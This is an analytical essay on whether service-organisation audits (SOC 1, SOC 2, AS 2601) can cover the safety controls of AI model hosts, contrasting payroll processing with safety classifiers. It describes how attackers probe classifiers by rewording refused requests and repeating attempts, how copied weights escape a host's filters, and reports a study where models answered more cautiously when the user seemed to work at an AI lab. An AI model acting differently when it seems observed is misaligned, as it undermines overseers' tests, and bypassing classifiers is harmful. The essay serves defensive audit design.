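How closely the auditor must examine a customer control depends on how it uses the report. According to CPA Canada, the auditor need not formally evaluate the control at the fifth step unless the general standard on assessing risks already requires it. If the auditor relies on a Type 2 report to do less checking of its own, the sixth step applies and it must test the control.

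In the user auditor's section of AS 2601, the duty to consider customer controls comes from a general rule rather than a separate step. The auditor must base its assessment of risk on both the report and its own work. For an audit that also covers internal control over financial reporting, AS 2601 refers the auditor to AS 2201. The Center for Audit Quality (2017) turns the general rule into questions for auditors of American brokers. They should ask which customer controls the report's objectives require, and whether the broker has designed them well and runs them effectively.

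The PCAOB's *Annual Report on the Interim Inspection Program* (2024) describes a case in which a broker had to keep its clients' securities in its possession or under its control. To do so, the broker used two reports from a supplier, one showing shortfalls of securities and the other showing which securities had been pledged as collateral. The supplier's SOC 1 report carried a clean opinion, but the broker's auditor found that it did not cover the supplier's controls over the collateral report, so the auditor tested the broker's own controls over that report. For the shortfall report, the auditor relied on the SOC 1, so it also tested the design and operation of the broker's controls that matched the customer controls the supplier had listed. The PCAOB presents this as good practice, not as a new rule.

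### When the customer has not run a control

Suppose the hospital group stopped approving changes to its records in July, when the employee who gave the second approval retired, a lapse like the one in an Open Exam Prep practice question. The processor's report would be as clean as before, but from July the user auditor could no longer use it as evidence that wages went only to real employees.

The auditor would first look for another control that catches the same error. If a manager checked every register against an independent staff list, testing that check may be enough. Otherwise the auditor can test the payments directly, for example by matching a sample of people on the payroll to contracts and ward rotas. This is more work, and the group will probably pay for it. If none of this gives enough evidence, AS 2601 requires the auditor to qualify or disclaim its opinion on the group's accounts.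 The standard also refers the auditor to the rules on reporting significant deficiencies in control, so the lapse may reach the group's board even if no money is missing.

The hospital group therefore has reason to read the list before its auditor does. A newer edition of the AU-C 402 guide says customers often believe they can rely totally on the supplier and need few or no controls of their own.

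### Nobody has to check a SOC 2 list

The documentation assistant has no such safeguard. ISA 402 covers services that feed into a customer's financial reporting, and CPA Canada warns that a SOC 2 report alone will probably not give a financial auditor enough evidence. The user auditor may therefore have little reason to read the application company's SOC 2 report, leaving that to the hospital group's security and purchasing staff. SOC 2's rules apply to the supplier and its auditor, and don't require the report's readers to check anything.

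Linford & Co says customers are responsible for these controls, and should look for them whenever they review a report and run them consistently for as long as they rely on it. The hospital group might learn from the application company's list, for example, that it must remove the logins of doctors who leave. If nobody removes them, no second auditor will find out, and the group's next set of accounts will get the same opinion as before.

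On a podcast by the law firm Jackson Lewis, Eric Ratcliffe of the audit firm 360 Advanced gives his impression that many recipients only check that a report has arrived, while larger organisations with experienced security teams read it. His minimum list of things to review includes the scope, the criteria, the tests and the remedies for any gaps, but leaves out the customer controls. One of the hosts mentions US Labor Department guidance under which those who run employee benefit plans have to assess their vendors' cybersecurity. That duty concerns the vendor's controls rather than the customer's own.

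The evidence on whether customers run these controls is indirect, because Marcum counts the controls that reports list rather than the customers who run them. Of the reports it covers, 54.9% had at least one exception, with access reviews accounting for 15.6% of the causes and the handling of departing staff for 12%. Customers commonly have to run these two controls as well. Suppliers have exceptions in them even in a year when they know an auditor will take a sample, so it would be surprising if customers whom nobody samples did better.

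Regulators' inspections show that the check in financial audits is imperfect too. According to CPA Canada, the country's audit regulator found in its 2022 inspections that auditors did not always sufficiently understand an outside supplier's services and how they affected the client's controls. *PCAOB staff offers observations, recommendations for auditors’ evaluation of audit evidence* (Atwood, 2024) reports that in both 2021 and 2022, 17% of the PCAOB's comment forms, in which inspectors record deficiencies, concerned auditors who had not sufficiently tested data from the company or from other sources, including service organisations. That figure concerns the accuracy of data and is not specific to customer controls.

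### The Snowflake thefts of 2024

Snowflake runs a cloud platform where other companies store and analyse data. In spring 2024, criminals logged in to many of its customers' accounts, copied the data and demanded money. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* dates the earliest evidence of the campaign to 14 April. According to CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks*, Snowflake and Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google Cloud, notified about 165 organisations that they might be exposed. This is the number of warnings, not confirmed thefts. The customers reportedly affected included Ticketmaster, Santander and Advance Auto Parts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* puts the criminals' gains above $2 million.

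The criminals used real passwords. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reports that most were stolen by malware on computers that did not belong to Snowflake. CyberScoop reports that some were several years old. The accounts they opened did not have multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password. iTnews adds that victims typically had not changed their passwords regularly, had let people connect from too many places, or both. Customers were responsible for all three precautions.

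SOC 2 reports have restricted readers, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether Snowflake's listed multi-factor authentication as a customer control. The thefts fit the pattern either way. If a provider promises only to require a valid password, thefts like these don't break that promise, because the criminals used valid passwords. They do break a promise to admit only authorised people, but the provider can still point to the customer's missing control.

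In 2024 Snowflake took over a control it had previously left to customers, multi-factor authentication. It said on 10 June that it was "developing a plan to require" customers to use it, CyberScoop reported. Later that year it announced that people signing in to newly created accounts would need a second factor by default, and that it would phase out password-only sign-in.

### When a supplier should take over a control

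The strongest reason to leave a control with the customer is that only the customer knows enough to run it. The payroll processor, for example, cannot tell whether a nurse on the payroll exists. Multi-factor authentication doesn't depend on knowledge that only the customer has. Snowflake could see from its own records which accounts had it switched on, and a single change to the login page would reach every customer.

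A supplier also needs a reason to assume that customers run a control. Under an AS 2601 rule on the processing of financial data, the service auditor should consider whether the supplier's design has weaknesses that could cause errors and that customers "would not generally be expected" to cover with their own controls. The same reasoning could apply to security. Before the thefts, Snowflake might have assumed that a company with valuable data would protect its logins. That assumption was hard to defend once Snowflake had warned roughly 165 customers, many of whom had not taken the same precaution.

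The people whose records the criminals took had no say in whether a ticket seller or a bank used a second factor, and the company that skipped it bore only part of the loss. A customer who weighs the nuisance of an extra login step against only its own risk will tend to do too little, which is an argument for the supplier to require it.

Requiring a second login check causes problems for some customers. Many customers' programs log in at night with nobody present to read a code from a phone, so they need another method before the old one stops. Customers who already check identity through their own login system gain little from a second check. A supplier that changes the rules suddenly may lock out a hospital. These problems justify long notice and exceptions that the supplier can see and count, but they don't justify leaving the setting off for everybody.

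Some controls can be shared. The payroll processor could refuse to release any payment until a second person at the hospital group has approved the register. The refusal would then be the processor's control, and the service auditor could test it by trying to release a payment without approval. If the processor also blocked unapproved changes to staff records, it would catch the July lapse, when the group stopped approving changes. But a manager could still approve a register of 4,001 names without counting them, so the processor would still have to rely on the group to read what it approves.

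## How AI serving differs from financial processing

The hospital group's manager can check a pay register against a staff list, but no other record matches the documentation assistant's output as closely. This is one of several reasons for doubting that a service auditor's report can cover the safety of an AI model, and some of those reasons are stronger than others. Several of the supposed differences have a counterexample, either a financial problem that resembles an AI problem or an AI problem that an auditor could treat like payroll.

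### Whether anyone can check the answer

A payslip has a correct answer that anyone with the hours, the pay rate and the tax table can recalculate. Auditors value this kind of evidence highly. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal control at American listed companies, ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again.

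If an auditor twice sends the same recording through an AI assistant that writes clinical notes, the assistant may produce two differently worded notes that are both acceptable. Comparing the notes therefore doesn't show whether either is correct. Safety judgements are even less clear-cut, because whether an answer about painkiller overdoses is harmful depends on who asked and why, and two careful reviewers can disagree.

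Some financial figures are harder to check than a payslip. Company accounts contain estimates, such as the share of loans that borrowers will never repay, and nobody can calculate the correct figure when the accounts are prepared. A clinical note, however, contains facts that can be checked, such as whether the dose matches the recording. An auditor could therefore recheck more of the assistant's work than critics allow, but deciding whether an answer was harmful takes judgment, as estimating loan losses does.

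Payroll also has totals that must agree. Gross pay has to equal net pay plus deductions, and the bank statement has to show the same net figure, so a missing payment causes a mismatch. A host can do something similar by checking that the requests it received equal those it answered, blocked or failed to process, and that each has a classifier verdict in the log. This would reveal traffic that bypassed the filter, but not the developer's faulty update in March, after which the classifier kept returning verdicts that let everything through. A sudden fall in the number of blocks might have raised suspicion, but the host has no independent record of how many harmful requests arrived, so it can't check whether the number of blocks is right.

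Payroll reconciliation has the same limit. When a clerk adds a fictitious nurse to the payroll, her salary appears in gross pay, in the deductions and on the bank statement, so the records balance. Reconciliation catches errors that make records disagree, and a harmful AI answer creates no disagreement that a host can check for.

### Attackers, strangers and dishonest customers

Payroll and AI services both face deliberate abuse as well as honest mistakes. The fictitious nurse is a case of deliberate abuse in payroll, and auditors have long planned for people like the clerk. The PCAOB holds that controls are usually more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and that colluding employees can get around them. It also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make them unpredictable. On the AI side, plenty of harm is accidental, such as a note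 that omits an allergy.

Trying to get past the controls takes less effort and carries less risk in AI serving than in financial processing. The clerk needs a job in the personnel office, and every false entry leaves a record under the clerk's own login. The thief with the stolen access key can send thousands of requests overnight, learn from each refusal and pass the wording that works to other people. Rate limits and account suspensions make this harder, so an auditor has reason to care about them as much as about the classifier.

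Services other than AI can also harm outsiders. The hospital's nurses have no contract with the payroll processor, and the people whose records criminals copied from Snowflake's customers had none with Snowflake. But an underpaid nurse has a payslip to check and an employer to complain to. A company that loses its files to malicious software cannot tell that a model helped to write the software, let alone which host served the model, so the host receives no complaint. The host therefore lacks information that other service organisations use to find problems. ContinuumCloud's *Type 2 SOC 1* (2025), a report on an American payroll and personnel system, lists messages from customers and other outsiders among the ways management learns of them.

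A report built around promises to customers can leave out harm to other people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits of leading AI developers should cover both deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour that harms third parties.

Customer controls also depend on the customer being honest. ContinuumCloud lists seven, including validating changes that affect payroll calculations, keeping passwords confidential and reporting compromised accounts. An honest employer has good reason to do these things. But if an account holder wants help making malicious software, the host cannot rely on them to run the filter that would block the request, so some other firm in the chain has to run it.

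Banks have needed controls aimed at their own customers for decades, because money launderers are account holders. American bank regulators had a separate statement on the models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April. But controls aimed at customers are unfamiliar in the payroll reports from which the SOC model developed.

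A dishonest customer also makes the report itself risky. A table showing which harmful requests got past the filter would be useful to an abuser, who may be one of the report's permitted readers. A federal payroll audit handled a similar risk by limiting access. The USDA Office of Inspector General withheld sensitive parts of its *Independent Service Auditor's Report on National Finance Center's Description* (2025) from the public because they might help someone get round the law. Under the National Finance Center's *Instructions for Requesting NFC SOC 1 Report*, customers can request the full version by email if they give their name, title and intended use. A host could copy this procedure, but an abuser with an account would state a respectable use. It would be safer to report failure rates and leave out the successful wordings.

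### Whether the law supplies a reader

In finance, the law can require an auditor to ask about a company's payroll processor. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law on corporate accounting, requires an outside auditor to report on internal control at larger listed companies. The PCAOB's standard for that work, AS 2201, also covers suppliers such as the payroll processor.

This requirement covers only financial reporting, even at a listed company. An unlisted hospital group falls outside section 404(b), so its user auditor examines the processor only as far as the ordinary audit of the accounts requires.

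No one is required to read a SOC 2 report, as the hospital group's list of customer controls showed. This difference from financial processing comes from legislation, so a legislature or a hospital regulator could change it without any advance in auditing. Legislation cannot solve the harder problem of recomputing a clinical note.

### How much error is too much

Financial auditors work with a threshold called materiality: an error is material, roughly, if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. The PCAOB defines a material weakness as a flaw in control that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected, and auditors need not test controls whose failure could not lead to such a misstatement. If the hospital group's 4,000 employees earn $3,000 a month on average, the yearly wage bill is $144 million. The fictitious nurse costs $36,000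 a year, or 0.025% of that, so a user auditor could miss her and still give a correct opinion on the accounts.

Harmful answers can't be added up the way financial errors can. One answer that helps somebody make a nerve agent may outweigh a million rude ones, and there is no accepted way to measure both on one scale.

Materiality in finance doesn't depend only on amounts. The PCAOB treats fraud by senior management as an indicator of a material weakness whatever the amount, and SOC 2 auditors decide whether controls over confidentiality work "in all material respects" without a monetary threshold. An auditor of a safety classifier could likewise set a tolerable failure rate for each category of content, accepting a few failures in a hundred for insults and almost none for nerve agents. This is workable in principle, but for categories like nerve agents the auditor would have to show that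 the failure rate is almost zero, and a sample of 25 is too small for that.

### What a clean sample proves

If the payroll processor's auditor samples 25 changes to the tax tables and finds a second approval on each, the auditor can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but not the exact rate.

Let p be the chance that any one test finds a failure, and assume that the tests are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the next. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 20%, a clean run of 25 would happen less than once in 200 samples, so the auditor can safely reject that figure. If p were 5%, a clean run would happen more than a quarter of the time, so the auditor can't reject it. The usual convention draws the line where a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

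(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table also shows how many of a million harmful requests would get through if a safety classifier failed at that rate.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in one million harmful requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 113,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
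| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is a worst plausible case, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Still, a clean sample of 25 from the processor's 300 changes is compatible with about 30 unapproved changes. Financial auditors can tolerate this uncertainty because they have other evidence. An unapproved change may still be correct, and the monthly recalculation of total tax may expose a wrong table. The PCAOB also requires the company's auditor to test the figures directly, however good the controls seem, and accepts that a control can be effective without being perfect. In AI serving, by contrast, a harmful request reaches the model when a classifier fails, and unless the model refuses it, no later total will reveal the failure.

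*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of requests with deployed models that process billions a day. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a billion requests would include a million harmful ones.

The AI auditor has the advantage of being able to run far more tests. The payroll auditor can test at most 300 changes, because the processor made only 300, while a program can send 3,000 requests to a classifier in an afternoon and perhaps three million in a few weeks. Someone still has to write realistic harmful requests and judge the doubtful results, which takes far more work than sending the requests.

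More tests add little information if they aren't independent. If a tester makes 3,000 requests by rephrasing 100 ideas 30 times each, and rephrasing rarely changes the verdict, the sample provides little more information than 100 independent tests would. The upper bound is then about 3% rather than 0.1%.

An attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly. Two classifiers can both let through 0.1% of a tester's requests but fail differently. One lets each request through with a probability of 0.1%. The other always blocks 999 of every 1,000 wordings and always passes the remaining one. A tester who tries each wording once can't tell them apart, but an attacker who finds a wording that passes the second classifier will send it again, and it will pass every time. A million copies of that request would produce a million failures, so the 1,000 in the table is not an upper limit.

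Repetition helps an attacker even against a model that nearly always refuses. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 300 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of about 95%. For requests with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Jones and colleagues give the chance that at least one succeeds as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to succeed.

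They also propose estimating each request's probability of success instead of recording a pass or a fail, then fitting a curve to the ten highest estimates and extending it to larger numbers of requests. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and used its models. The method also assumes that attackers draw their requests from the same pool as the testers and don't adapt, but a determined thief would violate that assumption. Unlike a series of passed tests, it would still give an auditor a way to report risk at the scale of real use.

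The test setting can distort a sample too. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, had given models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, though answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Payroll staff also take more care with an auditor in the room, and a Type 2 auditor deals with this by sampling records from months when no auditor was present. A host's auditor could sample old logs in the same way, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that reviewing random conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

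### Why auditors test an automated control once

Auditors don't always need a sample. When the audit firm A-LIGN examined ContinuumCloud's controls, it sampled software releases to check that each had a ticket, a quality test and a manager's approval, because employees can forget these steps. For an automatic email that warns staff when the production code changes, it inspected the settings and a single example, because a program with the right settings should work the same way each time.

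The PCAOB lets a company's auditor extend this reasoning from one year to the next, under the name benchmarking:

1. The auditor tests the automated control and records the result as a baseline.
2. In later years it keeps testing the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations.
3. It verifies that the automated control itself has not changed since the baseline.
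4. If the general controls work and the automated control is the same, it may conclude that the control still works without repeating the original test.

Service auditors have less latitude because they can no longer reduce their work based on last year's good results, but they apply the same reasoning within the period of a report.

The PCAOB also describes where the argument is weak. A program that calculates interest depends on its table of rates, so a change in the table can cause errors in an unchanged program. Programs that change often are poor candidates for this approach. The auditor also has to renew the baseline periodically, because the data may change. The standard's example is a control that assumes every amount in a file is positive and so stops working once negative amounts appear, even though the control itself has not changed.

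How much a few tests can show about a safety classifier depends on which claim the auditor is testing. If the claim is that the system sends every request to the classifier and blocks any that scores above the threshold, one test above the threshold and one below it, combined with good change control, are reasonable evidence that this rule holds. In the hospital example, though, the developer supplied the faulty threshold in March, so a test in January would have been worth little unless the host treated each of the developer's updates as one of its own changes and tested it.

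Financial processing follows written rules that an auditor can read, but a classifier meant to give harmful requests a high score has no such rule. A correct verdict on one request is also little evidence that the next will be correct, so one blocked request shows that the filter was on, but not how reliably it catches harmful requests.

Testing an AI safety control once is not enough, mainly because people invent new attacks, and nobody can test a wording that doesn't exist yet. These attacks are the classifier's equivalent of the negative amounts, and they are a problem even if the classifier gives the same score to the same text every time, as it may well do. Randomness is less of a problem. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same request may be refused on Monday and answered on Tuesday, but an operator can often turn the randomness down, and an auditor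 can measure its effect by repeating the test.

Payroll software also changes often, and ContinuumCloud sends its customers enhancements every month. After each release, however, last month's test cases still have the same correct answers unless the tax rules have changed, and an improvement to the leave calendar shouldn't affect tax. When a developer retrains an AI model to write better code, it adjusts parameters that also determine what the model refuses, so an approval signature on the new version is weak evidence that the old safety results still apply. The auditor can reuse its method for sampling releases, but should check each release's file for new test results as well as the signature.

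### Reports on models that have been replaced

ContinuumCloud's report covers the year to 30 April 2025, and the auditor signed it on 17 July, eleven weeks later. The USDA Office of Inspector General released its payroll report on 18 September 2025, covering the nine months to 30 June. Both reports were in one sense out of date when they were issued, because neither covered the weeks since its period ended.

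Having evidence only about the past does limited harm in a financial audit, because the user auditor is checking accounts for a year that is already over. But a hospital choosing a documentation assistant wants to know how the assistant will behave next month.

AI models can be replaced within months. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and had two successors by November. Suppose a host's Type 2 report covered the year to 30 June 2026 and, like ContinuumCloud's, appeared eleven weeks later. The auditor could have tested Fable 5 for a few weeks at most. A hospital that read the report in November and used Fable 5.2 would find no test of its model. Filters can change even faster, and without a new version number to alert anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under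 which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

Suppliers can shorten the period a report covers. The travel company ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers only December 2024 to February 2025. But a shorter period gives less evidence of whether controls keep working, and the PCAOB asks auditors to balance that loss against the benefit of testing close to the date that matters. Even a three-month report is out of date if the supplier replaces the model a week after the period ends.

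Suppliers commonly fill the gap with a bridge letter, in which management states that, as far as it knows, its controls have not changed significantly since the report's period ended. Linford & Co's *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters* explains that these letters cover the time between that date and the customer's year-end, and that most cover no more than three months. Grant Thornton's *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* notes that no formal guidance exists, but that a financial auditor generally wouldn't accept a longer letter as evidence. Some readers treat a bridge letter as equivalent to an audit report, although no independent person tests the claims in it.

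A customer of an AI service may not get a bridge letter. According to Salesforce's *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter*, the company signs these letters at the end of each quarter, only for its SOC 1 Type 2 report, and doesn't write them for individual customers. The hospital group would be asking for a letter covering a SOC 2 report.

If the host did write a bridge letter, it could reasonably extend the assurance about staff access and transcript deletion for another quarter, because those controls don't depend on which model is running. Extending the assurance about the classifier is harder to justify. Grant Thornton advises against bridge letters after significant changes to internal controls, but it's unclear whether a new model counts as one. The host could correctly argue that its controls are the same, because it still approves every release and runs every request through the classifier. But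 the hospital wouldn't know whether the classifier still recognises as many harmful requests, because a failure rate measured on one version doesn't carry over to the next.

The PCAOB expects a company's auditor to ask management what has changed at a supplier since the end of the period covered by the supplier's audit report. The auditor needs more evidence when the gap is longer or the changes are larger. It can get this evidence by asking the supplier for specific information, requesting further tests from a service auditor or visiting the supplier. For an AI service, the equivalent would be new test results with every new model or filter, and a quarterly letter could not replace them.

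### Intrusion detection and bank models

There is a good argument that all this asks too much of an audit. SOC 2 examinations already cover intrusion detection, spam filters and virus scanners, which face adversaries, miss some attacks and need constant updates. The auditor checks that these tools run on the right machines, receive updates and produce alerts that staff follow up. Readers don't expect a detection rate, and few people think these limits mean that SOC 2 cannot cover security.

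The argument refutes the claim that auditors cannot assess a safety classifier because it faces adversaries or makes mistakes. If a host committed to running one, a service auditor could use existing methods to give this kind of opinion. The opinion would show that the classifier was running and that staff handled its alerts. It would also have exposed the failure in March if the auditor had looked at the blocks before and after the update.

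A company that buys a poor intrusion detector is likely to suffer from the break-ins it misses, so it has a reason to choose a good one. A cloud AI host may lose nothing when its classifier misses a request for malicious software, so outsiders need to know how well the classifier works as well as whether it was on. The usual SOC 2 tests for intrusion detection don't measure how well a detector works.

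Bank regulation comes closer to addressing this. The Federal Reserve's guidance, written with two other agencies and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, covers models that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software, such as a payroll calculation. Under the guidance, a bank should check that a model's design is sound, compare its estimates with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The same principles apply to models from vendors that won't disclose their code. Internal auditors generally judge whether this validation was rigorous rather than repeat it.

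A service auditor could work the same way at an AI host. It could check that qualified people who didn't build the classifier had measured its failures, that they had done so again after every update, and that the host had acted on bad results. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a particular chemistry question is dangerous.

The comparison has limits, which the regulators partly acknowledge. A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize banks solely for departing from it. More seriously, a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid and can compare the result with the model's estimate, but a host seldom learns what anyone did with an answer that its classifier let through. Its validators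 therefore have to invent most of the harmful requests themselves and guess what attackers will try next.

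## Which model-hosting safety controls an auditor could test

A service auditor could check how a host validates its safety classifier, much as internal auditors check validation at a bank, but only after the host has made a claim that the auditor can measure. Accountants call the benchmarks for measuring such a claim "criteria," and American attestation standards let them accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable. *AT Section 101*, the PCAOB's version of these rules, requires criteria to be relevant to the subject, objective (free from bias), measurable in a reasonably consistent way, and complete enough to leave out nothing that would change the conclusion.

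The international list is similar. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that relevant criteria help the report's intended readers make decisions, and that criteria suited to a regulator may not suit a wider group. An engineer at the model developer and a purchasing manager at the hospital group may therefore need different criteria for the same classifier.

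Management has to defend the choice of criteria. Linford & Co's *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* explains that the responsible company asserts, in its own section of a SOC report, that the subject matter meets the criteria. The payroll processor can defend its choice easily because the authorities publish the tax rates.

### Three claims a host might make

Suppose the cloud host behind the hospital group's documentation assistant drafts a claim for its customers that "every request passes the safety classifier". The wording is ambiguous, even though a program can count requests and verdicts. "Passes" could mean that the request goes through the classifier or that the classifier clears it. "Every request" may or may not include overnight batches, images and requests from the host's own staff. The host also has to decide what happens when the classifier is too slow to reply.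 If the system then lets requests through, hundreds could go unfiltered on a busy afternoon, and the host could still truthfully say that it sent them all to the classifier.

The auditor could test a more precise version of the claim, that from 1 January to 31 December the host's gateway sent the full content of every customer request to the classifier and released no answer until the classifier had returned a verdict. This version is objective and measurable but incomplete, because it would have stayed true throughout the spring, when the developer's faulty threshold stopped the classifier from blocking anything.

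The host's next draft is "we review flagged accounts within 24 hours". The auditor would want to know when the 24 hours start, and whether a reviewer must read the flagged requests or merely open the file. The trigger for flagging an account matters even more. If the host raises it from 5 blocked requests a day to 50, staff have fewer accounts to review and meet the deadline more often, but they also look at fewer suspicious customers. A suitable criterion therefore has to fix both the trigger and the deadline. For example, it could require a reviewer to read the blocked requests of any account with five or more in a day, and to record a decision with reasons within 24 hours of the fifth. The auditor would not assess whether 24 hours is short enough to stop an overnight theft, unless the criteria covered that too.

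Outsiders care most about the claim that "the model does not help build weapons", but no accountant should accept it as it stands. The claim is neither objective nor measurable, because reviewers will disagree about which chemistry answers count as help. It also covers every possible wording of a request, so testing could never prove it, though a single bad answer would disprove it.

The host can make part of the claim testable by narrowing it. It might claim that on 2 June, version 4.2 of the classifier blocked 2,940 of 3,000 weapons-related requests in a named test set, and that reviewers had labelled those requests under a written rulebook. An auditor can check that, but a reader who wanted to know about weapons would learn only how the classifier handled those 3,000 requests that day. Each added detail makes the claim easier to measure but less relevant to the reader, and I see no wording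 that avoids this trade-off entirely.

Readers need access to the rulebook's criteria to understand the auditor's opinion, but detailed rules on nerve-agent chemistry would help an abuser as much as a list of the requests that got past the filter. The host could publish only the categories, or restrict the whole report to readers who have agreed to keep it confidential.

### A process that ran and the result it produced

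The repaired claims about the gateway and the account reviews are process claims, meaning claims that a step took place as the host described. The claim about 2,940 blocked requests is a result claim. The two kinds differ in what would disprove them. A missing log entry disproves a process claim, while harmful requests that get through disprove a result claim, at least if there are enough of them.

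"We measure the classifier's failure rate after every update" is a process claim. An auditor could confirm it for all 30 updates in a year even if the measurements showed that the classifier missed 40% of harmful requests. If the host also promised never to deploy a version that misses more than 2%, the auditor would compare the measured figure with that limit, but would still be relying on the host's measurement. The audit opinion is evidence of how well the classifier works only if the auditor also checks that the figure is right. In all of these cases, the auditor could write that the controls over classifier testing operated effectively, so a customer has to read the description of the control to know which case applies.

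Much of the auditing profession's experience is with processes. Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) proposes examining AI systems by the same principles as other infrastructure, since they share features such as authentication and access controls. It also says that AI often gives a "best guess", whereas financial statements need a correct answer every time. A host must therefore state any claim about results as a rate, with a limit that somebody must justify. Arman's *A&A Focus recap* (2025) reports that Cathy Cobey, who leads responsible AI at the accounting firm EY, told an AICPA webcast in July 2025 that assurance will probably need new frameworks for AI outcomes as well as governance controls.

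A process claim can also cover the whole year, because the gateway keeps a log every day, whereas a test result holds for one version on one date. The host can partly cover the time between tests by sending a few known harmful requests through the live service every hour, as the application company might do every week. Because the requests are few and fixed, this check mainly shows that the filter is running and gives a poor estimate of how much it misses.

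### An illustrative set of controls for the host

The table lists controls that the hospital group's model host could describe, and the test an auditor might run on each. Its figures are examples and do not come from any standard.

| Control | Auditor's test | What counts as a deviation | Shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only named people and programs can read the model's weights, and every copy needs two approvals | Compare the access list with the approvals; trace large transfers in the network log; try to read the files from an account without permission | Access without approval; an unapproved copy; a successful attempt | Process |
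| No model version or filter setting goes live without a safety evaluation and a signature from outside the product team | For each release, or a sample, compare the dates of the results, the signature and the launch, and the results with the host's limits | A launch before the results; a result over the limit with no recorded exception | Process |
| Servers load only approved versions | Recalculate the file fingerprints on selected servers; try to load an altered file on a test server | A server running anything else; a test server that accepts the altered file | Process |
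| The gateway releases no answer without a classifier verdict, and staff match the two logs daily | Match request numbers across the logs; inspect the follow-up of differences | An answer without a verdict; a day without matching; an unexplained difference | Process |
| Staff review flagged accounts within 24 hours | Calculate the delay for every alert; read a sample of cases for evidence of real review | A late or missing review; a closed case without a reason | Process |
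| The host checks who a customer is before granting high limits, and keeps suspended customers out | Inspect a sample of new accounts; search new accounts for the details of suspended ones | A missing check; a suspended customer with a new account | Process |
| The host contains a safety incident and warns the developer and affected customers within set times | Compare the timeline of each incident with the plan; if there were none, inspect the drill | A missed deadline; a known incident with no record | Process |
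| The classifier stays within set failure rates on a test set that its builders have not seen | Check how the host kept the set separate; rerun it on the live version; label a sample of the answers again | A failure rate above the limit; builders with access to the set | Result |

Only the classifier test in the last row measures how well a safeguard works. The controls in the other rows still matter because they determine whether customers get the safeguard that was measured.

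Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model on other computers without the host's classifier, logs or account checks. Security auditors routinely test protections against this kind of copying, but the audit report may not cover them. The host has promised the application company that it will keep transcripts confidential, but that promise need not extend to the weights, which belong to the developer. The developer is also the host's customer in this respect, so it has reason to demand a promise that covers them. An auditor might then test the protections thoroughly for a report written for developers, which the hospital group might never see.

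The release control covers only what the host counts as a release. Baker Tilly, an accounting and advisory firm, recommends testing models for accuracy, bias and error rates before deployment, and putting all updates, retraining and architecture changes through formal change management. If the host's procedure covered only its own changes to models, the developer's faulty threshold would have gone live without a signature, and the auditor would have found no deviation because the procedure did not require a signature. The description should therefore list filter thresholds and suppliers' updates among the changes that need approval.

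A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The auditor can record the fingerprint of the version that the host evaluated and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on a server. This detects an unapproved model, but it doesn't detect the right model running with the classifier switched off in the settings, unless the approved record includes the settings. It also doesn't prove which model answered a given doctor, since a host may run several versions at once and send some requests to an older one. To prove that, the log has to record the version alongside each answer.

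### Matching requests with verdicts

The host's daily check of the gateway's log against the classifier's can miss errors if it compares only totals. Suppose that in one day the gateway records 2,000,000 requests and the classifier records 2,000,000 verdicts, but the classifier handled 400 requests twice because a connection dropped and the gateway resent them, and 400 other requests never reached it. An auditor would find the missed requests only by matching request IDs across the two logs.

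Each of the 400 cases counts as a deviation if the customer received an answer. If the gateway held the answer back and the customer saw an error message, the control worked as the host described it. The daily matching is a separate control with its own deviations, such as a weekend when nobody ran it. If the matching lets the host find and fix 400 unfiltered answers the next morning, the auditor reports that the filtering control failed and the matching control worked.

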